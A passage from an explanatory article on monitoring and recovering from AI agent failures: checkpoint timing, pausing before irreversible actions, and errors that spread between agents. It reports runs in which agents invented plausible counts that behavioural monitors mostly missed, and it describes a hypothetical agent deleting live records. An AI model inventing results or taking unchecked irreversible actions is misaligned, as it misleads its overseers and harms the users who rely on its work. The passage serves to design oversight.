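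This theory applies directly to an agent whose server crashes, but less well to an agent that makes a mistake. A program is normally working correctly until it crashes, so the latest save is the best one. The calendar agent's work was wrong from step 12 onwards, so a save at step 50 would have preserved the mistake. Saving also takes little time for many agents. If a save takes one second and a failure occurs every hour, the best interval between saves is 85 seconds, even without a predictor. For such agents, a forecast is more useful for deciding when to go back to an earlier save, or whether to allow an irreversible action, than for deciding when to save.

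### When waiting is too late

Waiting works badly when the failure itself does the damage. Partnership on AI says the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether those actions can be reversed, and the agent's affordances, such as its freedom to choose tools and its memory between sessions. It lists handling sensitive personal data as high-stakes, and scheduling and summarising as low-stakes.

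A developer can decide whether to step in before a failure or wait for it by considering how much damage it would do and whether it could be undone. While the calendar agent edits code in a sandbox, mistakes do little harm and waiting is reasonable. Before it deletes records from a live database, even an uncertain warning may justify a pause. If a wrong deletion would do $10,000 of damage and there is a 1% chance that this one is wrong, the expected loss is $100, far more than a minute of someone's time is worth. Irreversibility alone isn't enough to justify a pause, since an agent can't unsend a routine message either, but a mistake in one may hardly matter.

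Waiting also doesn't work when nothing reveals the failure. In 30 runs without planted errors, Dubey found 11 failures. Seven of these were runs that ended without an answer, and a five-line program caught them all. Three others were invented counts, and the behavioural monitors caught only one. A wrong number that looks plausible can be detected only by comparing it with a source outside the run. Forecasting doesn't easily solve this problem, because a task without a final check also provides no outcomes for training a predictor. The developer first needs a way to check results, such as having people review a sample.

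Errors can also spread before anyone finds them. If a second agent sends invitations based on the calendar agent's wrong times, restoring the calendar won't recall the invitations. For agents within one company, AWS recommends dividing the work into stages and validating each stage's output before the next one uses it. This is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. For example, a company that restores its own database still can't roll back an order that its supplier's agent has already filled.
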